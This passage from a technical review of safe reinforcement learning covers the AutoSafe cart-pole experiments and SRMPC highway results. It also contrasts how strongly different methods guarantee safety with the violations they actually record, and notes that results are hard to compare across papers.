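With hard switching and an off-centre target, the intervention rate fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, the critic's error rose sharply and the policy stopped improving. This fits the aliasing problem described earlier, since every proposal that triggers a switch leads to the same outcome.

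With AutoSafe, the safe controller's share of the action kept falling. The learned sharpness was higher for more distant targets, so the safe controller did not intervene until the agent was closer to the boundary. In effect, the agent had learned to rely less on a safe controller whose goal differed from its own.

In three runs on a physical cart-pole, a small onboard computer ran AutoSafe at 50 decisions per second while a remote workstation updated the policy. The agent improved while operating safely and relied less on the safe controller over time. These runs tested only AutoSafe, so they are evidence that it is practical but don't show how it compares with other methods. Like PS2-RL, AutoSafe needs a model of the dynamics, which the designer uses to derive the safe controller and the safety margin. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a poor model can limit exploration and performance.

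### Model predictive control on a highway

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* applies a statewise multiplier to driving. The preprint dates from December 2025, but the work appeared at a 2023 conference, so it is not evidence about recent methods. Its planner repeatedly optimises a short trajectory and carries out only the first action. Such planners can run in real time by approximating the problem around their previous plan, but they may then miss a better plan that requires a different manoeuvre, such as passing on the other side. SRMPC instead approximates the problem around a trajectory from a learned policy.

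The policy's cost comes from a hand-designed safety index that combines distance and closing speed, so it can indicate danger before a collision. Each controller ran for 1,000 episodes in light traffic and 1,000 in dense traffic on a simulated three-lane highway, with a target speed of 25 m/s. An episode ended and counted as a failure if the vehicle collided or left the road.

| Traffic | Controller | Failed episodes (%) | Average speed (m/s) | Return per step |
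|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Learned policy alone | 30.8 | 23.1 | −13.4 |
| Light | Planner alone | 62.5 | 24.4 | −5.1 |
| Light | Both (SRMPC) | 21.5 | 24.6 | −3.1 |
| Dense | Learned policy alone | 54.0 | 22.5 | −16.4 |
| Dense | Planner alone | 78.8 | 24.8 | −2.4 |
| Dense | Both (SRMPC) | 35.3 | 24.5 | −4.0 |

The combination failed about a third less often than the policy alone and less than half as often as the planner, but it still failed in more than 20% of light-traffic episodes. Failure may have been unavoidable from some starts, because cars appeared at random speeds about 25 m apart, or about 15 m apart in dense traffic. Yun and colleagues screened out such starts, but the SRMPC experiments did not.

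Total return would give a misleading ranking here. In dense traffic, the planner's average return per episode was −334, compared with −1,211 for SRMPC, but part of that advantage came from crashing sooner. The planner's episodes lasted 139 steps on average, compared with 305 for SRMPC, and extra steps can't raise the return because the reward is never positive.

The experiment also doesn't show whether a separate multiplier for each state helped. By the end of training, the policy's failure rate was less than half that of ordinary PPO, but the policy differed from PPO in both its multiplier and its safety index. Testing a version with a single multiplier would have separated the two effects. The paper does not report how many policies were trained, so the results in the table could come from an unusually good or bad one.

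SRMPC also depends on a model. Its policy learns by trial and error, but its planner uses equations for the car's motion, and the program simulates the surrounding traffic to produce the policy's trajectory. On a real road, SRMPC would have to predict what other drivers will do.

### Guarantees and measured safety

In their review, Kushwaha and Biron rank methods by how strongly they enforce safety. Filters that combine a barrier with a Lyapunov function come first. A Lyapunov function measures distance from a goal state and must keep decreasing, so these filters aim to make the system settle as well as stay safe. Filters with a barrier alone come second. Lagrangian methods come third because they control only expected cost, and reward penalties come last because they provide no hard limit.

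The ranking is nearly reversed for scalability. Reward penalties and Lagrangian methods scale best to many state variables. Filters that combine a barrier condition with a Lyapunov condition scale worst, because the two conditions can conflict. The usual remedy is to relax the Lyapunov condition, which preserves the barrier but weakens the guarantee that the system will settle.

This ranking compares guarantees, and measured violations may not follow the same order. In both June 2026 papers, a reward penalty was safer than the Lagrangian method. Yun and colleagues' penalty of 1,000 gave nearly perfect safety on both tasks, while the worst SAC-Lagrangian models always failed. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty based on a Lyapunov function led to fewer violations than the Lagrangian method on all four tasks, including 19 versus 99 on the cart-pole. A well-chosen penalty can therefore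 be safer in practice than a poorly trained constraint, even though its guarantees are weaker.

Kushwaha and Biron warn that numerical results generally cannot be compared directly across papers, because the tasks, constraints and measures differ too much. Yun and colleagues count safe episodes from recoverable starts, Cao and colleagues count violations, and the SRMPC paper counts crashes from random starts. Even tasks with the same name can differ. SafeRL-Kit's cart-pole task limits the pole's angle and angular velocity, while Cao and colleagues limit the angle and the cart's position. Kushwaha and Biron recommend that future studies use Safe-Control-Gym, a shared set of simulated control tasks, to make results comparable.

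Differences in prior knowledge affect these comparisons as much as differences in tasks do. PS2-RL, AutoSafe and the shielding methods start with information that a cost critic would have to learn from violations, so their lead over SAC-Lagrangian comes partly from having a known model. Neither June 2026 paper tests FAC, EPO or USL, so the direct comparisons for those methods are still the ones in SafeRL-Kit, GUARD and ALaM's Safety-Gymnasium tests.
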